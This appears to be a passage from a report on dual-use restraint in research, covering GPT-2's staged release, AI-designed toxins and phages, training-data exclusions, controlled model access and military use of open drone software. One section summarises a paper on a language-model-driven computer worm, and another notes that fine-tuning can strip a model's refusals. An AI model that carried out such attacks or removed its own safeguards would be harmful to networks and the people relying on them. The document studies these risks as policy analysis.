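The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI cited when it released the largest version. Each of the last two versions in the table is roughly twice the size of the one before. The increase to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, but the increase to 1.5 billion raised it by only 0.19, so OpenAI concluded that the last release would add little risk.

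Between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. Cornell studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written text. Some partners signed a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use, and Solaiman and colleagues say the negotiations were extensive.

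OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code for it, and they seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed this discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of GPT-2. Much of that coverage was about how dangerous the model might be, so the announcement probably created some of the interest that worried the company.

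By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". We can't tell from this whether the delay worked, because the result would have been the same if the model were harmless, and OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

### Who copied the model and who copied the restraint

Delaying a model's release achieves little if others can quickly build the same model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University then trained their own 1.5-billion-weight model and published it before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no earlier experience of language modelling and that the computing cost about $50,000, which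 Google provided.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The loss was smaller than it might seem, because he reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that his version performed significantly worse than OpenAI's. Other developers followed OpenAI's example more deliberately. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 also kept their largest models private.

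Outsiders responded to OpenAI in both of the ways scholars had predicted. Some imitated its caution, while others were provoked into showing that caution was useless. OpenAI accepted that one group of the second kind was enough to put a similar model on the internet, but it kept to its original timetable, mainly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

Replication became much harder as models grew. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, OpenAI withheld the weights of its main models and sold access to the models instead. Openly published models similar in ability to GPT-3 took more than two years to appear, compared with less than nine months for GPT-2. But by then the company was also protecting a product, and the 2018 report had warned about this mixture of motives.

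### What researchers without access lost

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academics who worked on language reacted mostly badly to the original announcement. Some thought the model was nothing special and some suspected a publicity stunt, but they had no way to settle the matter. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before most researchers, and that it had published only a list of general risks rather than an assessment that others could check.

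EFF also compared GPT-2 with BERT, a language model that Google had released in full a few months earlier. Researchers were already building extensively on BERT for tasks such as answering questions. They could use only the smaller versions of GPT-2 unless they repeated OpenAI's work. The Brown team found only minimal details of how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and its repeated attempts to reach the original authors failed.

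Researchers trying to detect machine-written text had particular reason to object to the withholding of GPT-2, because the Grover project had found that a model that generates fake text is also one of the best tools for recognising it. In May 2019, OpenAI partly addressed this by publishing sample text from all four versions of GPT-2. Samples are enough to train a simple detector, but they don't show what the model writes when someone adapts it to a new purpose.

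To train their copy of the model OpenAI had withheld, the Brown students rebuilt its unpublished dataset from web pages and gave it away as OpenWebText. Four years later, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Other researchers might not have had this open resource if OpenAI had published the model and withheld only the data.

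Staged release also depended on good security. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that useful research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Impact statements at conferences

Most AI research reaches the public through conferences, whose organisers can set conditions for thousands of authors at once. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. The next year it moved the question into a checklist. Kaffee and colleagues report that the main conferences on language technology then made ethics statements compulsory too.

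These rules seem to have changed what authors write more than what they do. In a spring 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents thought misuse was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. They mostly discussed it when choosing an idea or writing the paper, and less after submission. Some named the ethics statement as their precaution. The statement does inform readers, but researchers usually write it after the model and code are finished, and someone who wants to misuse them can ignore it. Without a similar survey from before 2020, nobody can say how much of this attention the rules produced.

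The burden on harmless research is small, since most authors need only write a paragraph or answer a few questions. But they may need more help than they get. Only 37.5% of the respondents felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse, and 14% had no support. Kaffee and colleagues also object that existing ethics reviews focus on a study's participants and largely ignore what others might do with the results.

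### Publishing a warning without the details

Impact statements accompany research that has some other purpose. In two well-known cases, the finding was the danger itself, and the researchers had to decide how much of their evidence to publish.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that software for designing medicines had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours, including some already known as chemical weapons. They did not publish the structures of the new molecules, release the model that had proposed them or make any of the molecules. They recommended that developers of such software let others use it through a website and share the code only on request.

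Withholding the structures did almost no harm to medical research, because nobody developing a drug needs a list of suspected poisons. But readers could not check how many of the 40,000 molecules would be toxic, or whether a chemist could make them. The claim was alarming and hard to test, much like the California laboratory's report of a new botulinum toxin. It still did some good by drawing attention to misuse. The researchers admitted that they had never thought seriously about it, and many readers probably had not either.

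*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that spreads between computers and uses a language model to work out how to attack each one. The paper discusses misuse before the introduction and follows the ethical standards of computer-security conferences, so in this field at least, conference rules have shaped what authors disclose.

The authors, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, restrained themselves both in the experiment and in the paper:

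- They ran the worm only on an isolated network, and did not give it abilities that would have made it harder to notice but were not needed to prove the point.
- They left parts of its design, its tools and some experimental details out of the paper, and restricted the code and data to their own team.
- They consulted university officials and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing.
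- They promised to publish the test environment and their containment practices, so that others could study defences safely.

For each cut, they asked whether it would stop other researchers from understanding the threat. The plan is more careful than OpenAI's was in 2019, and most of it should hinder defenders little. Its weakness is that they released the paper while the university was still setting up the procedure for approved researchers to request the code. Until that procedure works, other security researchers cannot fully check the results. The US advisory board had the same problem in late 2011, when it recommended redacting the two bird flu papers before there was a system for sharing the missing parts.

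Redaction also cannot hide the main finding, that such a worm is possible using models anyone can download. This may encourage criminals to try. Guan and colleagues concluded that informing defenders mattered more. That seems right, because criminals with the necessary skill were likely to try anyway, and companies that don't expect such an attack will not prepare for it.

### Commitments by protein designers

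In March 2024, more than 90 protein designers, who use AI to invent proteins for medicines and materials, signed a set of commitments based on the fact that a computer design is harmless until someone makes the molecule. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to assess the risks of their software, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. They did not promise to stop designing any kind of protein or to keep their models private.

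This restraint placed little burden on researchers, because most laboratories already bought DNA from large suppliers that screened their orders. It is only as effective as the screening. *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* (Pappas, 2026) reports that in 2025 Microsoft researchers found that some toxic proteins redesigned by AI could pass the checks, and that suppliers soon received improved software. The Microsoft team published its general findings and left the sensitive data and code with an independent biosecurity organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which decides who may see them. Paul Keim had wanted something similar for the botulinum sequence ten years earlier.

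### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers of some biological models have gone further and limited what the models learn. Evo 2, for example, is a genome language model, which is trained on DNA much as an ordinary language model is trained on text. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about nine trillion letters drawn from every branch of life, and the patterns it picked up help scientists judge the effect of a mutation or design a new sequence. Its developers published it openly, but they first removed the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

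*Protein Set Transformer* lists three similar limits set by other teams. The training data for the first Evo model left out the same kinds of virus. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained on data without viral sequences or certain dangerous pathogens. The public website of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, blocks predictions for some viral proteins.

The exclusion works in that it makes the model worse at the excluded subject. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that Evo 2 did poorly in its developers' tests on proteins from human viruses. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, leaving out the data weakened both the model's general grasp of those viruses and its predictions about them.

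Removing this knowledge from models directly hinders harmless virology. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models* describes how virologists use sequence models to work out what an unfamiliar viral protein does, predict the effects of mutations and watch for new pathogens. A scientist who wants to know whether a mutation in a bird flu virus is worrying needs the knowledge that the developers took out. The same prediction can help a vaccine developer or someone who wants to do harm, so clearer wording would not solve this problem, although it might have spared the seasonal flu projects that stopped during the US funding pause.

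The loss mainly affects scientists who study human viruses, who need other tools. Those who study bacteria, crops or human genetic disease can use Evo 2 much as they would have done anyway. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* says that both technical and biosafety obstacles have held back the use of general models in virology. Its authors built their own model for viruses, so they had some reason to stress the gap. But the technical obstacle is real, since many viruses evolve so fast that related ones no longer look alike. Even a model trained on everything would probably be weaker on viruses than on bacteria.

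Researchers who build models of viruses have to assess the danger themselves. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model for studying the variety of viruses in nature and judges its risk to be low. Only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and 1% infect any mammal, so the model probably learned little that is specific to those viruses. This reasoning is sensible for this model, but the researchers who judged the risk also wanted to publish.

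### The debate over AI-designed viruses

In August 2026 *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used models from the Evo family to design new versions of a phage, a virus that infects only bacteria. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked, and together they could kill *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural phage. Doctors might one day use mixtures of such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac, 2026) reports that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States.

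The team chose a well-studied, harmless phage and used models trained without data on human viruses. 张 (2026) reports from China, in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*, that the team also advised anyone designing whole genomes to consult safety experts throughout the project. These precautions were largely voluntary.

In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke called the exclusion of human viruses "commendable", but added that others could partly get round it and that nobody yet knows how easily or how far. Openly released models are particularly exposed to such workarounds because their developers cannot see what people do with their copies. Exclusion is therefore better understood as a way to make misuse harder than as a permanent barrier.

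Inglesby and Hanke wanted new oversight from bodies such as the NIH and the World Health Organization. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, wanted scientists to be very cautious about designing viruses that infect more complex life. Bloomfield and his colleagues propose tiered access to the training data, similar to laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and only approved users could get the small part that teaches a model how viruses spread, cause disease or escape treatment. This would restrict virologists less than complete exclusion, since a vaccine laboratory could apply for the data it needs.

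The proposal assumes that someone can tell which data are dangerous. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND told Pappas that scientists do not know how training data translate into a model's abilities. To design a particular virus, a model might need data on that virus's own group, or data on more distant relatives might be enough. If distant relatives are enough, the restricted tier would have to be much larger and cover far more harmless research. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that policymakers also worry that too much regulation could stop useful work.

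The debate came late for the phage models, because the researchers had posted their paper online in September 2025, eleven months before *Science* printed it, and people had already adapted the published model for other tasks. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore argues for testing such models before wider release, while their developers can still change their minds. Other safeguards, such as DNA screening, laboratory rules and outbreak monitoring, can still work after release. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for such layers of defence to be in place before the technology becomes much more capable.

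### Withdrawn datasets

In 2019 Microsoft and Duke University withdrew image and video datasets they had already published. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million pictures of roughly 100,000 people, and Duke's DukeMTMC contained surveillance footage of people walking across its campus. Researchers had used both to train systems that recognise faces or follow individuals. Most of the people shown had never agreed to this, and critics objected that the systems helped governments watch their citizens.

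*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers continued to use both datasets after the official copies were taken down, because other people had kept copies or built new datasets from them. Some of the new datasets did not indicate that their source had been withdrawn.

Microsoft's and Duke's withdrawals of their datasets mainly affected researchers who respected them. These researchers lost a standard test for comparing their work with earlier results, while less scrupulous developers carried on as before. Microsoft and Duke could have made the withdrawals more effective by explaining prominently why the data were gone and asking journals not to accept papers that used them. These steps would still not have reached companies or police forces that do not publish. Developers who leave data out before the first release, as Evo 2's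 did, do not have to track down copies of it later.

### Controlled access in late 2026

Controlled access avoids the problem of copies because the model stays on its owner's computers. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This arrangement uses the method that the 2018 report suggested, but management made it, so it is not voluntary restraint by researchers.

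The split is meant to reduce an awkward side effect of safeguards. Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless people. Suppose that a share $b$ of all biology requests is dangerous, and that the filter refuses a share $d$ of the dangerous requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of refusals that are mistakes is then

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+d\,b}$$

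Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter refuses 95% of them and 1% of the harmless ones. It would refuse 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. The developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless requests to 0.01% to bring mistakes down to about half of all refusals. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about detectors of machine-written text. The best detectors were right about 90 to 95% of the time, and the company thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

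If approved organisations send 80% of the harmless requests and no longer face the filter, the number of wrongful refusals in the example drops from 10,000 to 2,000. The remaining 2,000 would probably fall on students, small companies, independent security researchers and scientists in countries whose institutions the company doesn't know. Some of them could apply for approval, but that takes time, and a security researcher may need an answer within hours of an attack. The NIH took so long to review one application to study the Covid virus that the delay became a reason to reject it.

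Requiring approval also gives the company power over its users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described this problem in staged release, where outside testers might fear losing early access if they published something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral board choose the testers instead. Such a board would also suit models like Mythos. A biologist whose request a company had turned down could appeal to people outside the company, and a security researcher could criticise the model without risking their access.

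A more basic limit is that controlled access covers only the models that companies keep to themselves. Guan and colleagues point out that refusals and usage limits on commercial services would not stop their worm, because it relied on a model that attackers could run themselves.

### Openness against withholding

In 2019, Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He wrote that society has to restrict technologies that destroy things, but that the best protection against technologies that deceive people is for everyone to know that the deception is possible. His example was Stalin, who could remove his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang thought Photoshop had done relatively little harm because everybody knows about it. He also argued that published code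 lets others repeat an experiment, catch exaggerated claims and build on the work quickly.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, questioned whether access to AI is always good and doubted the comparison with Photoshop. Public scepticism is only a partial defence, because people who know that machines can write convincing emails may still answer one, and may also start to distrust genuine ones. But the two articles disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for unusually dangerous work if the developers named a release date, which OpenAI had not done in February 2019.

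EFF also objected to OpenAI's comparison with computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it to the company, waits for a fix, and then publishes. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, so there was no natural point at which to end the wait. The same is partly true of the worm, because no single manufacturer can fix every network, but defenders can use a delay to close known weaknesses and learn to spot such attacks.

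Much of this disagreement arises because people estimate the facts differently. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace it to beliefs about how large the risks are, how likely withholding is to work, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expected much stronger models within a few years could support the GPT-2 delay as practice while thinking GPT-2 itself fairly harmless. The cautious side was right that more dangerous systems would arrive soon. Companies now offer models that need safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it helps that they had already developed ways to test and release a model in stages.

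GPT-2's critics were right about how likely withholding was to work. Students copied the model within months, and the researchers who lost most were those who wanted to study its risks. There is a stronger case for excluding data on human viruses from biological models, because the possible harm is physical and could spread across the world. Even Zhang wanted to restrict that kind of technology. But the exclusion also does more damage to research than withholding GPT-2 did, because it hinders the people who would have to respond to the next pandemic. Giving vetted virologists restricted access to the data would reduce that damage, provided that the vetting is quick.

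Few organisations can afford to train the largest models, and each decision to withhold one leaves more knowledge with them, whatever the model's risk. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that legitimate procedures could ease this concern by preventing laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend borrowing such a procedure from biology, where reviewers ask whether a project falls into one of seven categories of concern. They have adapted these categories to language models. For example, "disrupts immunity" becomes overwhelming the tools that detect false content. But the adapted categories are so broad that they would cover most research on powerful language models, including GPT-2. Reviewers would have to either apply them strictly, which would delay a great deal of harmless work, or rely on their own judgement.

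## Limits on openly shared robotics, drone and AI software, 2009 to 2026

The developers of Evo 2 removed human viruses from its training data because they would have little control over the model's use once they published it. Most makers of drone software, by contrast, published their code for hobbyists and only began to think about weapons later, when anyone who wanted a copy already had one.

### What authors still control

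Authors who put a program online keep control of the official version. They choose which changes to accept, when to release updates and whose questions to answer. They usually also own the copyright, so they can set conditions on copying and sue people who break them. But they don't have the same control over copies, and they can't stop others from starting a fork, a separate version with its own maintainers. Phil Zimmermann was in this position with PGP in 1991.

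Developers of an AI model with open weights keep even less control over its use than developers of an openly shared autopilot. An autopilot needs regular fixes and has to work with each new sensor and circuit board, so its users have a reason to stay on good terms with its developers. Model weights keep working without updates. Users can also train the model further on other documents, which may remove the refusals its developers trained into it.

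### ArduPilot's origins and pledge

ArduPilot is a free autopilot program that uses a vehicle's GPS and motion sensors to steer it along a route the user has marked on a map. In 2007 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, started a website for amateur drone builders while making an uncrewed aircraft out of Lego. The next year Jordi Muñoz won a contest with a helicopter that flew itself. The two founded a company, 3D Robotics, which released the first ArduPilot circuit board in 2009, and Jason Short rewrote the software that winter. According to the project history on ArduPilot's website, by 2014 people were using the software in search and rescue and had found a missing light aircraft in Florida.

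The founders did not run the project for long. Short handed his part to another developer in 2012, and 3D Robotics stopped paying for development in March 2016, after which the remaining developers set up a non-profit organisation. That September the Dronecode Foundation, an industry body, removed ArduPilot because of its licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer recipients its source code. Many manufacturers prefer to keep their changes private. The two organisations later took very different views of weapons, which had played no part in the dispute.

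In January 2018 ArduPilot's developers adopted a code of conduct, promising to "not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot 2018). They must also try to find out what a piece of work is for if there is reason to suspect a military purpose. Most of the code applies only when people are representing the project, but the rule on weapons also covers contributors' private lives and other jobs.

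| Activity | Does the pledge cover it? | What the project can do |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor changes the code to support a weapon | Yes | Reject the change, ban the contributor |
| A contributor builds or tests an armed drone elsewhere | Yes | Ban the contributor |
| A developer knowingly helps someone arm a drone | Yes | Discipline the developer |
| A stranger downloads the software and arms a drone | No | Refuse to help |
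| A company sells an altered version to an army | No, unless its staff contribute to the project | Insist that the buyer can get the source code |

The developers could hardly have put the ban into the licence instead. The GPL lets users run the program for any purpose and forbids anyone who passes it on from adding further restrictions. To change the licence, the project would need the agreement of everyone who owns part of the code, including people who left years ago. Even then, the old versions would stay available under the GPL.

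ArduPilot has since extended the ban to AI coding assistants, in a file of instructions that they read before working on its code. The assistants must never generate code that supports weaponisation, and whoever submits the code they generate remains responsible for it. Every copy of ArduPilot's code includes the file, but anyone who makes a fork can delete it.

### Questions on the forum

The pledge has its most direct effect on the project's forum, where volunteers answer users' technical questions. When a user asked how well ArduPilot resisted electronic jamming in Ukraine, a project member replied that the project did not discuss military matters. Another user had already offered general advice about shielding the electronics. Such a refusal can also leave a civilian without an answer, since jamming disrupts rescue drones near a war zone.

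The pledge is harder to apply to functions that serve peaceful and military purposes equally well. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team says that the project fully supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can be very close to a weapon. Another user had "always cringed a bit" at functions for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because calculating where a bag will land is the same problem as aiming a bomb. A rescue team must solve the same problem to drop water or medicine to a stranded walker. ArduPilot kept these functions, so both rescuers and people who wanted to drop bombs could still use them.

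A second rule in the code of conduct restricts peaceful work more clearly. Developers may not knowingly assist projects in which ArduPilot controls human lives, such as crewed aircraft, because nobody has certified it for that. This means they could not help an engineer design a drone to carry injured people to hospital. The rule is meant to prevent accidents and is sensible for software written by volunteers.

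### The attack on Russian airbases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked airbases deep inside Russia with more than 100 small drones it had smuggled into the country in containers on lorries. Rudra, in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*, cites Ukrainian reports of 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged. Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, gives a much lower American estimate of about 20 aircraft hit, 10 of which were destroyed.

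The name ArduPilot was visible in the videos of the attack. ITC.ua's *The drones that destroyed the Russian planes were controlled by ArduPilot software* (2025) reports that operators steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, through a modem attached to a small, cheap computer. Signals on such a connection arrive late and sometimes not at all, and ArduPilot's automatic flight modes helped the operators cope with the gaps. A rescue drone needs the same ability when a hill blocks its signal.

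Under a video of the attack, Anderson wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Short wrote that he would never have predicted it "in a million years" and had "just wanted to make flying robots". ITC.ua described the creators as delighted, and 404 Media as in awe. Their posts sound more astonished than proud or ashamed. Both men had stopped running the project years before it adopted its pledge.

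The team member in the forum thread called military use of ArduPilot regrettable and admitted that the software had served as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The team member wrote that the team could do little beyond not supporting or advertising such projects. Users disagreed about military use. One asked whether there was a way to prevent it, another described ArduPilot drones defending civilians and wrote that people have a right to freedom, and a third wanted the thread closed before it turned into a list of weapons.

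Nobody has shown that the pledge delayed the attack. Ukraine's engineers had about a year and a half to prepare, and in *CORVO DRONES*, another thread on the forum, a user reported second-hand that many Ukrainian pilots were already running the software. The pledge did keep the project from taking part. Whether that was right depends on one's view of the attack, since the bombers were of a type Russia used against Ukraine.

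### Betaflight, ROS and a military dialect for drones

Betaflight is an open program that stabilises small, fast drones, and hobbyists use it mainly for racing and acrobatics. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in drones that crash into their targets and explode. iFlight, which makes small, fast drones, objected to military use in a June 2023 statement, *iFlight Statement On Military Use Of FPV Drones*, saying that its products were for civilian use only. It later conceded that it could not influence what happened to a drone after selling it. iFlight had told its distributors not to sell to customers in conflict zones or maintain their drones, a restriction that would also affect Ukrainian farmers and fire brigades.

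The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of open programs that let a robot's cameras, motors and planning software exchange data. Laboratories worldwide use it, which lets researchers build on one another's work. The US Army supports a military version, ROS-M, and needed nobody's permission because the licence for the core of ROS allows any use. In *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a member of the ROS community complained that people in the early drone industry had liked to ignore the dual-use nature of their work, and warned that ROS developers faced the same choice.

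Dronecode has openly taken up military work. It maintains MAVLink, the standard set of messages that drones and ground stations exchange, which ArduPilot also uses. In May 2026 it started a group to develop MAVLink-M, a military extension. Dronecode Foundation's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink-Military Working Group in Washington, D.C* lists targeting, engagement and the arming of payloads among the group's first subjects. Over two days in July, engineers from 14 companies got seven combinations of equipment working with the draft of MAVLink-M, as Widdows (2026) reports in *Dronecode Hackathon Demonstrates Cross-Vendor MAVLink-Military Integrations*.

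Dronecode's reason for the military standard was that companies had begun adding private extensions, which would have split MAVLink into incompatible versions (*MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement*, 2026). That split would also have hurt civilian users, so they may benefit from the standard. The new messages have a reserved range of identification numbers, so a civilian project can leave them out and still process all the others. ArduPilot's developers can therefore keep their pledge and continue using MAVLink, although its maintainers are now making weapons easier to connect.

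### Redmon leaves computer vision

Joseph Redmon, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was the main developer of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in pictures. Earlier systems examined many parts of an image one after another, but YOLO predicts all the objects in a single pass, so it is fast enough for live video. Redmon and his colleagues published it in 2015 and gave the code away with almost no conditions.

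In the 2018 paper on the third version, Redmon wrote that he hoped most people were using computer vision for things like counting zebras in a national park, and drily noted that the US Navy's research office was one of his funders. In February 2020 he said on Twitter that he had stopped working on computer vision because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

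Two months after Redmon left, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published YOLOv4, which they reported to be about 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last version. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 that June, and further versions have followed almost every year since. The field lost a talented researcher, but his departure caused no visible delay because other people had the code and the published method, and Bochkovskiy had long maintained a copy of the code.

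That was good for peaceful users, who apply YOLO to medical scans, crops and wildlife. It also means Redmon's decision had no measurable effect on the uses that troubled him. He did not claim it would, and a person may reasonably refuse to contribute to something without expecting to stop it. If he had left in 2014, before he published anything, the effect might have been larger, but he could not have known then how people would use his work.

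### Licences that forbid military use

Authors who want to bind users as well as contributors can try a use-restricted licence. Meta used one for Llama 2, a language model whose weights it published in July 2023. Meta's management made that decision, but researchers can use the same clauses for models they publish.

| Clause | What the user accepts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user may run, copy and alter the model | Someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see the terms |
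| Forbidden uses | No military, warfare or espionage work, among other things | Meta cannot observe a model on a private computer |
| Passing it on | Anyone who distributes the model must include the licence | One person who leaves it out breaks the chain |
| Very large companies | Firms with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission | This protects Meta's business and has no bearing on weapons |
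| Termination | A user who breaks the terms must stop and delete the model | Meta first has to find out |
| Disputes | Californian courts decide them | A foreign army can ignore them |

Only the rights owner can enforce such a licence, so a village hit by a drone could not sue for breach of it. Meta could, but it might not want to sue a valuable customer. American courts have enforced the conditions of open licences since a 2008 case about software for model railways, but that case concerned code that a person had written. It is less certain that copyright protects an AI model's weights, because a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, Meta can rely only on its contract with people who accepted the terms. Under federal law, copyright owners can claim money from the US government for infringement, but they cannot get a court order to stop it.

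Many software developers would not call a program with such a licence open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that a licence not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity. This rule also has a practical reason, because a rescue robot may combine several hundred packages from different authors. If twenty of their licences forbade "military" use but defined it differently, the builders would need a lawyer to find out whether they could sell the robot to a coastguard that belongs to the navy. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, told Hamill that open-source licensing makes "no judgement on who uses the software or what for" and leaves that to lawmakers.

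Licences also vary widely in the uses they forbid. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids exploiting children, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime, but it does not mention weapons. Researchers who adopt a standard responsible-use licence may therefore be wrong to assume that it prohibits military use.

Very little evidence shows whether people obey these licences, and the best-known case is a violation. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, described a chatbot for military intelligence that they had built on Llama 2. After Reuters reported this on 1 November, Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not switch off the researchers' copy.

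Three days later Meta announced an exception allowing US defence and national security agencies, and companies working for them, to use Llama. It soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to more allies in Europe and Asia. The general ban remained for everyone else. One contractor, Scale AI, introduced a version called Defense Llama, and later that month *The Intercept* reported that weapons experts had found the airstrike advice shown in its advertising worthless.

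The American contractors apparently wanted permission before they sold Llama to the Pentagon, which suggests that the ban had restrained companies that Meta could sue. The ban did not restrain the Chinese army researchers. Boulanin and colleagues expect the open release of very capable models to affect how countries compete in military AI, and a licence that only law-abiding firms respect may give an advantage to countries whose developers ignore it. Such a licence can also deter harmless users. A military hospital in Kenya that wanted to summarise patients' records with Llama 2 would have had good reason to worry about the word "military", and no exception to rely on.

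### Robot makers' promises

In October 2022 six organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots, such as walking robots that can do many jobs. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree and Open Robotics, which maintained ROS. They promised not to arm such robots or help others do so, to check customers' plans where possible, and to look for technical ways to reduce the risk. They also asked governments to act, but did not object to the existing technology that countries use to defend themselves.

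Most of the companies that were likely to break the letter's promise did not sign it. Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robot had appeared with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade show a year earlier, was not a signatory. In 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed an armed robot dog that looked like a Unitree product, and Unitree denied selling to the army. If the denial is true, Unitree may have kept its promise even though the robot was armed. Open Robotics was in a similar position, because the Army could go on building ROS-M without its help.

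A company that makes a machine has more control over its use than one that only publishes code. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to weaponise its robots, and Righetti and Boulanin cite it as a firm that already uses the kind of measures they recommend, such as denying software updates and revoking access. These measures work best for an expensive robot that needs its manufacturer's parts and service, and would work poorly for a cheap drone that its owner intends to destroy on its first flight.

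Such promises also depend on who is running the company, as Google's did. The American drone maker Skydio had long stated in its published principles that it would not arm its aircraft. In June 2026, while that promise was still on the company's website, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong" and that weaponisation was "not our place to decide", according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026).

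### The 2026 roadmap

In their January 2026 roadmap for robotics, Righetti and Boulanin note that biologists have safety rules and their preprint servers screen papers for dangerous content, whereas roboticists can upload almost anything without being asked about risk. They want universities to teach dual-use risks in ordinary engineering courses, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to their work. They also want funders, journals and conferences to reward researchers who assess the risks of publishing, and professional societies to supply checklists and perhaps prizes. These steps would take researchers some time but would otherwise have little effect on peaceful research.

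Righetti and Boulanin's third proposal is more demanding. Robotics organisations would sort research and applications into low-risk, medium-risk, high-risk and unacceptable. Low-risk work would stay open. For riskier work, conferences and preprint servers might screen papers, and code repositories might ask users to prove their identity and state their purpose, as companies that sell synthetic DNA already do. Mainstream journals and conferences would exclude unacceptable applications. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that a laboratory, company or government could abuse this system to close off its research, and they ask for clear rules and a community effort to prevent that. They also want someone to record real cases of misuse, which would show whether the categories match the research that armies and armed groups actually use.

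Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses of robots are off limits. The two admit that this will be difficult, because states have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and are still far from agreement. They suggest that individual laboratories start by writing their own terms of use.

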